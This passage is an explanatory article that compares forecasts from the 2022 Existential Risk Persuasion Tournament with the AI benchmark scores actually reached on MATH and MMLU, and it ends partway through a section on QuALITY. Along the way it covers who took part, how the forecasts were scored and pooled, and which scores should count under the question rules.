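# How 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecasts of AI benchmark scores compared with results in 2024 and 2025

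## The 2022 tournament and how its AI benchmark questions worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a forecasting contest that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, some of them subject experts and others forecasters with strong track records, estimated how likely it was that nuclear war, disease, climate change or artificial intelligence would kill a large part of humanity. They also answered dozens of smaller questions with nearer dates, four of which concerned AI at exams and contests. Three were about how well the best AI system would do on a fixed set of test questions, and the fourth was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's strongest school-age mathematicians. All four now have answers, and each time AI did better than the typical forecaster in either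 group had expected.

FRI hoped the smaller questions would show whether people who were right about the near future also held a particular view of the far future. These questions had to settle in two or three years, because nobody can score a forecast about human extinction by 2100 for a very long time, if ever.

### Who took part

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) uses "superforecaster" to mean a generalist with a strong record on earlier short-range questions. The term comes from Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which ran tournaments on topics such as foreign elections and the price of gold and identified the people who stayed accurate over a year or two. A commenter on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, FRI's 2023 notice of the first results, pointed out that "short" here means up to two years. Questions about AI scores in 2024 are at the edge of that range, and the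 Olympiad question, which had no near date attached, is beyond it.

In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said that to recruit experts, FRI wrote to people in university labs, industry and think tanks who worked on AI, climate, biological or nuclear risk, and asked its contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted applicants by publications and work history, and a third broke ties. FRI wanted each field's share of experts to match that field's share of the questions, so AI specialists outnumbered climate specialists.

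Karger acknowledged that the participants were a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months forecasting. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement has a long-standing interest in AI risk, so the experts might have been more attentive to AI progress than a random sample of AI researchers. A gap between the two groups therefore isn't a clean measure of the value of technical expertise.

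FRI's publications give the same total of 169 participants but differ on how many were superforecasters and how many were experts. Rose Hadshar, writing with FRI about the AI forecasts, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while other FRI material has 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Neither Karger's spoken figures (about 100 superforecasters, and between 80 and 100 experts) nor a later FRI survey, which 78 superforecasters answered, settles which split is correct.

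Most of the 169 participants probably never answered the benchmark questions. Everyone had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction. FRI gave each person a random subset of the remaining questions, which were shorter-run and numbered 45 by Karger's count, and let people answer more if they wanted to. (FRI's usual total of 172 questions probably counts each target year as a separate question.) Hadshar reports how many people answered two other AI questions. Between 32 and 34 superforecasters and nine AI specialists forecast when an AI system would meet a demanding list of criteria. Between 27 and 32 superforecasters and five AI specialists forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists.

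The benchmark questions drew on the same pool of forecasters under the same rule, so the groups were probably about that size, with around thirty superforecasters and about ten or fewer AI specialists. In a group of nine, the median is a single person's forecast, the fifth highest.

Figures for "experts" and "domain experts" on the same question can cover different groups of people. FRI distinguishes domain experts, who answer in their own field, from experts in other fields and from generalists in existential risk. On the AI questions, domain experts are AI specialists. In *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, a post about spending on AI training and progress in algorithms, FRI pooled all the experts because so few AI specialists had answered.

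### Four stages and two kinds of prize

Participants first made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's. FRI then put superforecasters in teams with other superforecasters, and experts in teams with experts from all the fields, and asked them to revise their forecasts. In the third stage, it merged teams so that superforecasters and experts would debate each other. In the final stage, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. FRI asked participants to explain their forecasts at every stage, and according to Karger they produced more than five million words.

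Karger, who read the discussions as an administrator, thought some were "incredibly high quality" and compared others to two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. One participant, commenting on FRI's announcement, recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics and then waiting, usually more than a week, for a teammate to respond, by which time they had forgotten the details. About 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out. Karger doubts that this changed the final numbers much, since those who stayed hardly changed their forecasts and those who left probably wouldn't have either. He conceded that FRI had asked too many questions. On the shorter-run ones, too few people forecast at both the start and the end for FRI to measure how discussion changed their views, so its published figures for those questions are final-stage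 forecasts.

The tournament offered two kinds of payment. For questions that would settle soon, FRI held back part of its grant to pay forecasters bonuses in 2024 and 2030 based on their accuracy. It calculated these with a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting exactly what they believe.

Suppose a forecaster gives a score of *q* as their 95th percentile, meaning they see a 5% chance that the true result, *x*, will be higher. Under a standard scoring rule for percentiles (FRI's own formula may differ), the penalty is 0.95 × (*x* − *q*) if the result is above *q* and 0.05 × (*q* − *x*) if it is below. Raising *q* by one point reduces the penalty by 0.95 if the result is higher and increases it by 0.05 if it is lower. These effects balance when the forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance of a higher result, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty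 by reporting their true 95th percentile.

The second prize was for persuasion, and FRI used it for questions that would resolve too late to pay forecasters for accuracy. FRI asked participants to predict what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and offered bonuses to those who did this accurately and also wrote persuasive explanations. There is some evidence for this approach. Karger and colleagues had earlier given short-run questions to 1,500 members of the public, split into three groups of 500. One group had no incentive, the second earned money for accuracy, and the third earned money for matching superforecasters' forecasts. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both did better than the group with no incentive. For benchmark scores in 2024, FRI could pay for accuracy directly.

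Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, but forecasters had already seen months of striking results from less famous language models. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, dates the typical first-stage forecast to July 2022 and the typical final-stage forecast to October.

In a comment on Steinhardt's post, at least one participant reported skipping the tournament's question on MMLU, one of the three benchmarks, because they had known GPT-4's result "many months before the public". GPT-4, OpenAI's next large model, came out in March 2023. Abstaining was proper, but it removed a very well-informed forecast from a small group.

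### What the benchmark questions asked

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions on which researchers score AI systems, usually by the share of correct answers. Because the questions stay the same, scores from different years are comparable, at least in principle. The tournament used three:

- MATH consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and the system has to produce the answer itself.
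- MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice exams, from high-school to postgraduate level.
- QuALITY consists of multiple-choice questions about long English texts. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, describe passages of about 5,000 tokens on average (a token is a word or a piece of one), and questions by writers who had read the whole passage.

For each benchmark, FRI asked forecasters to predict the state of the art, meaning the best score that any AI system would have reached by a given date. That score could never fall, and a single strong paper from any laboratory could raise it.

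Forecasting the "best score" also requires rules about which scores count. The fullest statement of these rules comes from a related project, a set of forecasts on MATH and MMLU that Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned from the forecasting company Hypermind in 2021. Some tournament participants cited that project in their reasoning. Steinhardt defines the target as the highest accuracy that anyone had credibly claimed for any machine-learning system, subject to conditions such as not training on the test questions.

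Those conditions affected the MATH result. As of 30 June 2023, the best score that counted was 69.6%. Another technique in the same research added about ten points, but Steinhardt ruled it out because it used training data that the rules didn't allow. Weeks later, another paper reported 84.3% from a version of GPT-4 that could write and run its own code. One commenter, apparently involved in collecting the human scores for MATH, argued that this shouldn't count, because many competition problems have a limited range of possible answers and a short program can try a thousand of them. Another commenter observed that nothing in the text of the public question on the forecasting site Metaculus seemed to exclude it.

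A difference of fifteen points is as large as many of the forecasting errors at issue, so it would be a mistake to apply a score from one question to another without checking the rules. For example, *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (elifland, 2022), a Metaculus question about QuALITY, covered only the harder questions and deducted a fraction of a point for each wrong answer, so its scores aren't plain accuracy.

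### The deadline

Accounts of the results give three different deadlines for the benchmark questions: 30 June 2024, the end of 2024, and June 2025. The year was clearly 2024, though. Steinhardt wanted to score the tournament's forecasts in the summer of 2023 but couldn't do so fully because FRI had asked only about 2024 and 2030. Karger's account of the bonuses names the same two years.

The June 2025 date seems to come from confusion with the date of the scoring. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in September 2025, covers 38 questions that had settled by the middle of that year, including the Olympiad question, which settled in July. The Hypermind series may have added to the confusion, since it ran to 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025, according to the Metaculus page *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*.

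Of the two 2024 dates, 30 June is more likely. It matches the Hypermind convention for two of the same three datasets, and most press reports give it. The end-of-year date may come from a different AI question, about the cost of the largest training run, since in the 2024 interview Karger was still waiting for the end of the year to see how far off those forecasts were. The date matters because models improved quickly in the second half of 2024, so a later cut-off includes higher scores. If the date was 30 June, forecasters were predicting twenty months ahead from the tournament's close.

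### From percentiles to a probability

Tournament participants forecast each score as a set of percentiles, including the 5th, 50th and 95th, rather than as a single number. The 50th percentile is the median, the value the forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. The range from the 5th to the 95th should contain the result nine times in ten.

A forecast's error can be measured in two ways. One is to subtract the median forecast from the result, but the difference in points ignores how sure the forecaster was. A fifteen-point miss is worse for a forecaster who thought a ten-point miss was nearly impossible. The other way is to find the probability that the forecast gave to a result at least as good as the actual one. FRI's headline figures are probabilities of this kind.

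A curve drawn through a forecaster's stated percentiles gives the probability they assigned to scores above the actual result. In this invented example, three forecasters predict the best AI score on a benchmark, and the actual result is 80%.

| Invented forecaster | 50th percentile | 95th percentile | Chance of 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60 | 90 | 20% |
| Ben | 55 | 70 | under 5% |
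| Chloe | 75 | 85 | 27.5% |

A score of 80 is two-thirds of the way from Anna's median (60) to her 95th percentile (90). If her cumulative probability rises in a straight line between those points, at 80 it is two-thirds of the way from 50% to 95%, or 80%. That leaves a 20% chance of a score of 80 or better. The result is above the highest percentile Ben gave, so his forecast implies only that the chance of a score that high was below 5%. Whether that becomes 4% or 0.1% depends on the shape the scorer assumes for the tail.

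The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) pools forecasts by taking the median, which limits the effect of one extreme answer. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that pooled forecasts were considerably more accurate than individual ones. Taking the median of the three chances in the last column gives 20%. Another method is to pool the percentiles first, which gives a group median of 60 and a group 95th percentile of 85. A score of 80 is four-fifths of the way between those two scores, so the pooled curve gives a 14% chance of scoring at least 80. Both methods are valid and use the same three people's forecasts, so a difference of a few percentage points between two groups of this size may be due as much to the pooling method as to forecasting skill.

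The Olympiad question asked for a year, and an earlier year is the more advanced outcome, so the relevant chance is the part of the curve below the actual date, not above it as in the other questions. FRI puts the superforecasters' chance of gold by July 2025 at 2.3%. The lowest percentile stated in Ben's forecast was the 5th, so the exact figure probably depends in part on how FRI drew the tail.

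## MATH: competition mathematics problems

The best published score on MATH had been 6.9% for over a year when researchers at Google announced a score of 50.3% on 29 June 2022, just as the tournament began. Forecasters then had to predict how high the record would be by 2024. It reached about 88%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists had given a 21.4% chance to a score at least that high, and superforecasters had given it 9.3%.

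### The problems and the marking

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, with 5,000 reserved for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty.

In one of the easier MATH problems, Tom has six marbles, of which three are yellow and look the same and the others are red, green and blue. The solver must find how many different pairs he can choose. There is one pair with two yellow marbles and six ways to choose two of the four colors, so the answer is 7. In a harder problem, the solver must find the product of the real parts of the two complex solutions of x² + 2x = i, which is (1 − √2)/2.

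A system can show its working, but only the final answer counts. The system puts that answer in a marked box, and a program compares it with the correct answer. The program ignores spaces and missing units, and treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. There is no partial credit, and a right answer reached through faulty reasoning earns full marks.

Hendrycks and colleagues also gave 20 random test problems to six university students, who had one hour to solve them by hand. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8. A three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 and missed the other two because of arithmetic errors. These scores are rough because each problem was worth five percentage points.

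The human scores still shaped how people read the machine scores. In *Language models surprised us*, Ajeya (2023) thought that most college-educated adults would get well under half the problems right. Matthew Barnett, who wrote a public forecasting question about the benchmark, downloaded the dataset and disagreed, replying that many of the problems, perhaps most, were routine calculation and that the students' scores may have reflected the time limit more than the difficulty. If he is right, a machine score of 50% was less impressive than the human scores made it seem.

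### From 7% to 50%

Hendrycks and colleagues, who built MATH, expected slow progress, partly because making models bigger barely raised scores. The score of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, rose from 5.4% to 6.9% as the model grew fifteenfold. GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger again, scored 5.2%, though it hadn't had the same extra training on mathematics exercises. Extending the trend, the researchers calculated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to reach 40%, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. They concluded that MATH needed new methods. They also found that models did worse when they wrote out their working before answering.

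Fifteen months later, a model called Minerva broke the record, partly by writing out its working. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes how Minerva was made by further training PaLM, Google's general language model with 540 billion parameters, on web pages and research papers full of mathematics. PaLM scored 8.8% on MATH. Minerva, given four worked examples to imitate, scored 33.6% with a single attempt at each problem.

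The researchers then had Minerva attempt each problem 64 times and took the most common final answer, which raised its score to 50.3%. Voting works because wrong attempts tend to give different answers, so the correct answer can be the most common one even when most attempts fail. Mathematical training accounted for about 25 of the 41.5 points between PaLM's score and the new record, and voting for about 17.

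The old record of 6.9% was also well below what existing models could do. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that OpenAI's latest public model scored 19.1%, but nobody had published that result before 29 June, so a forecaster who looked up the state of the art before then would have started from 6.9%.

### Two rounds of forecasts

In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, and Minerva had already scored less than five points below that. Steinhardt, who co-wrote the MATH paper, thinks the superforecasters had missed the Minerva result. This is plausible, because the typical first-stage forecast dates from July 2022, just weeks after the Minerva paper came out, and some forecasters may have run out of time to look for news.

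The AI specialists' first-stage forecasts were much higher, perhaps only because they had read the paper. Hearing about a new result within weeks is an advantage in forecasting AI, but it is a different skill from judging where a trend will go.

By the final stage, the specialists' median forecast was a score of 80%, and their 95th percentile was 95%. The superforecasters had changed their forecast substantially. Their median was lower than the specialists', and their 95th percentile was now between 89% and 95%, judging by a comparison with the Metaculus crowd forecast a year later. If the superforecasters' cumulative probability rose in a straight line from their median to their 95th percentile, a 9.3% chance of the actual result fits a median of 50% with a 95th percentile of about 92%, or a median of 70% with a 95th percentile of about 90%.

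Persuasion may not have caused the rise of 34 points or more in the 95th percentile. Minerva became widely known during the same months, some participants dropped out, and the people who forecast at the end weren't necessarily those who had forecast at the start. The simplest explanation is that the superforecasters found out about Minerva from teammates or the news.

### The score that settled the question

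| Published | System | Score | How the system reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | GPT-2 | 6.9% | Extra training on mathematics exercises |
| June 2022 | Minerva | 50.3% | Majority vote over 64 attempts, no outside tools |
| By June 2023 | GPT-4, trained further | 69.6% | Training on worked solutions, one step per line |
| August 2023 | GPT-4 with code | 84.3% | Wrote and ran its own programs |
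| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo with MACM | 87.92% | Checked its own steps and ran code; tested on a third of the questions |
| By end of 2024 | Probably OpenAI's o1 | 94.8% | Tested on a subset of 500 questions |

The 69.6% score was partly accidental. The researchers had GPT-4 write solutions to the training problems, then trained it on the ones that reached the correct answer. They did this only to make its output tidy, step-by-step and easy to check, but Steinhardt guesses that the training added about eight points.

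Press reports give the score used to settle the forecasts as 87.82%, achieved by GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. The figure almost certainly comes from *MACM* (Lei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which reported 87.92% for the same model in the same month, so somebody probably miscopied a digit.

MACM is a prompting method that involves no new training. GPT-4 Turbo plays three roles. As the Thinker, it lists what the problem gives and asks for, then proposes a new fact that follows from the list. As the Judge, which may answer only true or false, it accepts or rejects each proposed fact, then decides whether the list now has enough facts to solve the problem. If not, the Thinker tries again, up to five times. As the Executor, it does the final calculation.

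GPT-4 Turbo wrote and ran programs to do its calculations, and when one failed, it rewrote the program and tried again. One example in the paper shows a mistake that code can't fix. The task is to find the sum of the values of α for which the fraction (x² + 5x + α)/(x² + 7x − 44) simplifies to one linear expression over another. The denominator is (x + 11)(x − 4), so the numerator must share one of those factors. That makes α either −66 or −36, and the sum is −102. On its own, GPT-4 Turbo wrongly assumed that the numerator had to contain both factors and wrote a program based on that assumption. Under MACM, the Thinker made the same mistake, but the Judge rejected it.

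With plain prompting, the same model scored 72.78%, seven points below the AI specialists' median forecast. The checking procedure added about 15 points, which put the result nearly eight points above that median. The question asked for the best score anyone had reached, so the higher figure is the right one to use. An ordinary user of the same model, however, would have got a score below the specialists' forecast.

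Lei and colleagues tested MACM on a random third of the questions. Random sampling could shift the score by one or two points in either direction, which is too little to change the conclusion.

### What the result means for each forecast

The specialists' median of 80% and 95th percentile of 95% are enough to check FRI's 21.4%. The result of 87.82% lies just over halfway between them. If the cumulative probability rises in a straight line between the two percentiles, the chance of a score at least that high is about 26.5%. A bell curve through the same percentiles gives 19.6%, because more of its probability lies close to the median. FRI's figure falls between the two, as expected if FRI drew a smooth curve or combined individual forecasts in a slightly different way.

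The answer depends much more on the date. Barnett (2021) asked on Metaculus for the best score by the start of 2025 in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, which resolved at 94.8%.

| Score used | Experts' chance, straight line | Experts' chance, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 87.82% (April 2024) | 26.5% | 19.6% |
| 94.8% (end of 2024) | 5.6% | 5.2% |

With an end-of-year deadline, the specialists' forecast would have been a bad miss instead of a reasonable one. The probability they gave to a score as high as the actual one would have dropped from about one in five to about one in twenty. The superforecasters would have done even worse, since 94.8% is almost certainly above their 95th percentile, which puts the probability they gave it below 5%. The score used to settle the question implies that FRI used the earlier date, which made both groups' forecasts look better.

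The 94.8% score also has a weakness, because it probably comes from only 500 questions. It probably belongs to o1, a model OpenAI announced in September 2024 that works through a problem at length before answering. *HARP* (2024), which introduced a harder set of mathematics problems, notes that the o1 scores come from MATH-500, a subset of the test questions. On 500 questions, 94.8% is 474 correct answers, and chance alone could account for about two points either way. Even at 92.8%, the chance the specialists gave to a score that high would have been below 12%.

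### Whether calculators and code should count

A commenter on Steinhardt's review objected to the 84.3% from GPT-4 with code because a short program can often find the answer by trying every possibility. The same objection could be made to a score like MACM's.

The commenter's main objection was that running programs defeats the purpose of the test. Most MATH problems come from competitions that ban calculators, and they are written with that ban in mind. Short scripts can solve many problems from the AIME, the invitational exam that supplies the hardest questions. A score obtained this way measures whether a system can write such a script, and he thought it gave almost no information about problem-solving. The human scores also came from people working by hand, so comparing them with a machine that runs programs isn't fair. He had no objection to calculators on MMLU, because many of the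 exams behind that benchmark allow them.

Others disagreed. One argued that there is no clear line between model and calculator, because both run on the same hardware and a model could in theory contain a part that works as a calculator. The objector replied that exams draw this line by banning calculators while allowing mental arithmetic. Another commenter argued that tools should count because benchmarks are ultimately meant to show what AI systems can do, and in practice nobody can keep those systems from using tools.

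MACM's scores by subject partly support the objection. MACM reached 98% in number theory and in counting and probability, where trying every possibility often works, but only 62.7% in geometry. Code alone is not enough, though, because GPT-4 Turbo could also run programs under plain prompting and still got more than a quarter of the problems wrong.

Before the tournament closed, researchers already distinguished scores achieved with outside tools from scores achieved without them. Lewkowycz and colleagues gave Minerva no outside tools because they wanted to test the model's own reasoning, and they described the code-writing approach as complementary to theirs. A forecaster who started from Minerva's 50.3% and assumed the same conditions in 2024 was answering a slightly different question from the one that MACM's score resolved. If many forecasters did this, some of the apparent error comes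 from the question's rules and is weak evidence about their judgment.

A ban on code might have made the forecasts look better at the end of June 2024, but it would have made no difference by the end of December. A comment from early 2022 had already ruled out calculators on Barnett's question, which resolved at 94.8%. By December 2024, *HARP* also listed a score of 86.5% that Google had reported for Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of its general-purpose models. If the tournament question had resolved at 86.5%, the straight-line method would have put the specialists' probability for that result at about 30%, four percentage points higher than for MACM's.

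### The forecasts for 2030

FRI also asked forecasters to predict the best MATH score in 2030. By the end of 2024 the best score was already 94.8%, if a score on 500 questions counts. The best score can't fall, so any median forecast for 2030 below 94.8% was too low. The forecasters whom Steinhardt commissioned in 2021 expected about 80% in 2028, and GPT-4 with code passed that in August 2023.

With only about five points left to gain, the 2030 question can no longer separate good forecasters from bad ones very well. Vals AI, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, archived its version of MATH after the top models passed 90%. Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* uses only the 1,324 hardest test questions, because models still had some room to improve on those when Epoch AI chose them.

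Another problem is that the questions and answers have been public since 2021. Vals AI says models may have seen the test questions during training, in which case high scores partly reflect memorization. Steinhardt's rules forbade training on the test questions, but outsiders can't easily check this for a commercial model whose training data is secret. Even without this problem, a high score on MATH was limited evidence of ability on harder problems. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 86.5% on MATH but only 58.1% on the *HARP* problems and 9.6% on the hardest of them.

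## MMLU: multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, during the tournament, and published its MMLU score of 86.4% the following March. In mid-2024 the headline score for the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic was only 88.7%. So a model that could score nearly that high already existed when the forecasters made their final predictions, although hardly any of them could have known how well it did. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters had given a 7.2% chance of a score as high as the actual one, and AI specialists had given 25%.

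### The exams

Dan Hendrycks, who also led the work on MATH, introduced MMLU with colleagues in September 2020. It has about 14,000 test questions in subjects from elementary mathematics to law, medicine and virology. Many of the questions come from practice material for real exams, such as the GRE, which American graduate schools use for admissions. Each question has four options, and the system only has to pick the right one.

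In one physics question, a dropped ball accelerates downward at 9.8 m/s². The system must choose the ball's acceleration just after someone throws it downward instead, ignoring air resistance. The options are 9.8 m/s², more than that, less than that, or impossible to say without the speed of the throw. The answer is 9.8 m/s², because gravity is the only force on the ball after it leaves the hand.

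Guessing earns 25% on average, so a low score overstates how much a system knows. A system that scores 44% by knowing some of the answers and guessing the rest knows only about a quarter of them. GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020, when most other models did little better than chance. By the same calculation, a system that scores 86.4% knows about 82% of the answers.

People without special training, whom Hendrycks and colleagues recruited online, scored 34.5%. The researchers estimated expert level at 89.8%, which Ajeya describes as the 95th percentile of human test-takers within each subject. This estimate is less precise than it looks because the researchers had to guess for exams with no published results.

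Some of the official answers are wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) reports a recheck of 5,700 questions and estimates that 6.49% of the benchmark's questions contain some kind of error, so the highest realistic score is roughly 93% or 94%.

### One large step

| Published | System | Score | How the system answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | GPT-3 | 44% | Picked an option directly |
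| March 2022 | Chinchilla | 67.5% | Picked an option directly |
| October 2022 | Flan-PaLM | 75.2% | Reasoned first, then took a majority vote |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4% | Picked an option directly |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra | 90.0% | Reasoned through each question 32 times and voted |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 88.7% | Reasoned first, one attempt |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.7% | Picked an option directly |
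| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | Saw five examples and reasoned first |

When the tournament began, the record was 67.5%, set by Chinchilla, a model from Google's sister company DeepMind. Metaculus gives the same figure for 30 June 2022. In October, eleven days before forecasting closed, Google published Flan-PaLM, a version of its PaLM model further trained to follow instructions. The typical final-stage forecast dates from the same month, so many forecasters may never have seen Flan-PaLM's score.

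GPT-4, which came out four and a half months after the tournament closed, accounts for most of the rise that forecasters had to predict. It contributed 18.9 of the 21.2 points between the June 2022 record of 67.5% and 88.7%, or 11.2 of 13.5 points if the rise is measured from Flan-PaLM's score. The next fifteen months added about two points, or four counting Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best score. Part of the two-point gain came from the method of testing. When GPT-4o had to answer directly, as GPT-4 had, it scored 87.2%, less than a point above GPT-4.

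OpenAI showed GPT-4 five example questions, and it answered without further training for the exams, written reasoning or the ability to look anything up. Steinhardt, who published his own MMLU forecast in July 2022, had listed larger models, better prompts for written reasoning and letting models look things up as possible sources of improvement. He concluded afterward that nearly all the improvement had come from scale, and that he had probably underrated it a little.

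Ajeya reports that both groups in the tournament also expected the most expensive AI training run in 2030 to cost only around $100 million to $180 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. A forecaster who thought spending would stay that low for the rest of the decade had little reason to expect a much larger model within five months.

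A rough calculation also suggests why progress then slowed. In a comment on *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, one reader compared the share of questions that models got wrong with the amount of computation used to train them. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, got 30% wrong. GPT-4 got 13.6% wrong, and the commenter estimated that it used about 55 times as much computation. On the trend through these models and an older, much smaller one, cutting the errors to 7% would take around forty times as much computation as GPT-4. The estimates for GPT-4 are guesses, since OpenAI never published the figure, but it is common for each further point to take more computation than the last.

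### What the two groups forecast

Combining FRI's probabilities with a comparison Steinhardt made in August 2023 shows roughly where each group's forecast lay. The Metaculus crowd's median for June 2024 was then 90.2%, and the crowd saw about an even chance of a result above the superforecasters' 95th percentile, so that percentile must have been close to 90%. The crowd saw about a 30% chance of a result above the specialists' 95th percentile, which was probably around 92%.

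The medians are estimates based on the assumption that each group's forecast was roughly a bell curve. A bell curve with a 5% chance of a score above 90.2% and a 7.2% chance of one above 88.7% has a median of about 77%. The same method gives the specialists a median of about 86%.

| For mid-2024 | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Median (estimated) | about 77% | about 86% |
| 95th percentile (estimated) | about 90% | about 92% |
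| Median's error against 88.7% | about 12 points | about 3 points |
| Chance given to 88.7% or more (FRI) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Chance given to 86.4% or more (estimated) | about 12% | about 50% |

The superforecasters' median is the least reliable number here, because moving their 95th percentile by half a point would shift the median by about four points. The median is unlikely to be far too high, though, because drawing a straight line between the percentiles instead of a curve would put it below 60%, lower than the record at the start of the tournament.

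If these estimates are about right, the specialists did well. GPT-4 reached their median more than a year early, and the record then barely rose, so their forecast for 2024 was only a few points too low. The superforecasters gave roughly a one-in-eight chance that the June 2024 record would be as high as the March 2023 record. Their median was only a point or two above the score Flan-PaLM had reached twenty months before the forecast date.

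The specialists' result depends on leaving out two higher scores. Google announced Gemini Ultra's 90.0% in December 2023, six months before the likely deadline, and Anthropic reported 90.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Under Metaculus's rules, any score that a laboratory reports in a paper or through its official channels is eligible, so both should count. If FRI had settled the question on 90.4%, the probability that the specialists had given to the outcome would have fallen from 25% to about 11%, and the superforecasters' from 7.2% to about 5%.

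Gemini Ultra could reasonably be left out, because it scored 83.7% when it answered directly, which was worse than GPT-4, and set its record with a compute-heavy procedure of 32 attempts per question. Claude's 90.4% is harder to leave out, because it relied on written reasoning, as did GPT-4o's 88.7%. Besides, the tournament asked for the best score, and the MATH question appears to have been settled on a score that also depended on an elaborate procedure.

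### Predicting a jump two years ahead

Progress on MMLU came in steps, so a forecast for a single date was partly a bet on timing. If GPT-4 had come out in August 2024 and no other model had matched it, a forecast of 77% would have looked far more accurate, even if the forecaster's view of what language models could do was the same. The two-year window made timing matter less, because forecasters only needed to expect that there would probably be another big release, not know which month it would come. The specialists seem to have allowed for this, but most of the superforecasters didn't.

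Past scores suggested a result above the superforecasters' median, even without any knowledge of OpenAI's plans. The record had risen from 44% to 67.5% in 21 months. Two more years of gains at that speed would bring it to about 94%, which is at or above the practical ceiling. A more cautious assumption is that the share of wrong answers, which had fallen from 56% to 32.5%, would keep shrinking by the same proportion. Two more years at that rate would bring it down to about 17.5%, for a score of 82.5%. The actual result lies between the two projections.

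The cautious extrapolation was more accurate than the superforecasters' median and takes a minute to calculate, though a forecaster could fairly doubt that a trend based on two data points would last. Similarly, FRI found that across all 38 settled questions, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that just extended the current trend.

### The participant who already knew

The participant who skipped this question because they already knew GPT-4's score had also taken part in the Hypermind forecasts, and skipped several other questions for the same reason. In the comments on their account, one reader argued that a prediction market ought to encourage insiders to trade, because the aim is an accurate forecast. The reply was that people who test a company's unreleased model owe the company secrecy, and that trading on such knowledge wrongs the company, not the market. The tournament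 wasn't a market, but it did pay for accuracy, so an insider who answered would have been earning money from confidential information.

An insider's forecast would have barely changed the group's median anyway, because adding one very high forecast to a group of nine moves the median only halfway to the next forecast up. The insider could have changed the result much more by sharing what they knew with teammates, but they weren't free to do that.

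Outsiders had one weaker clue. OpenAI had released GPT-3 more than two years earlier and was likely working on a successor. It is difficult to decide how much weight to give unreleased models when forecasting benchmark records. The published record in October 2022 was 75.2%, but the best score any laboratory had obtained was probably at least ten points higher.

### The forecasts for 2030

FRI also asked participants to forecast the best MMLU score in 2030, and the record is already close to the maximum. In September 2024 OpenAI reported 92.3% for o1, about the specialists' 95th-percentile forecast for June 2024. Any median forecast for 2030 below 92.3% is already too low.

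A forecast of 98% or 99% is also likely to be wrong, because a system that answered every question correctly would still lose points where the answer key is wrong. The record could go much higher only if models learned the key's mistakes along with its correct answers. That could happen, since the questions and answers are public, as they are for MATH.

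## QuALITY: questions about long texts

The test answers for QuALITY are secret, unlike those for MATH and MMLU. To get a score, a laboratory has to submit its system's answers to the leaderboard kept by the benchmark's creators at New York University, and few have done so since the tournament. The record in mid-2024 was a year old. It was the AI result that AI specialists and superforecasters both came closest to predicting. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the specialists had given a 43.5% chance to a score at least that high, and the superforecasters had given it 20.1%.

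### The passages and the hard questions

QuALITY has 6,737 questions on 381 texts, each about 1,500 to 6,000 words long. Most of the texts are science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and many of the rest are articles from the magazine *Slate*. An average text takes about 25 minutes to read.

Pang and colleagues hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, to write questions with four possible answers. Five other people then tried each question. After reading the question and the options, they had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, then five more seconds to choose. About half of the questions went into the hard subset because most of these five people got them wrong, but people with unlimited time agreed on an answer.

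One easy question asks what a character called Russell fears most. A keyword search would probably find the answer, which is being lost and alone. A hard question asks how a woman called Sara feels about a Chevrolet advertisement. She regrets reacting before watching all of it, so the reader has to follow how her view changed.

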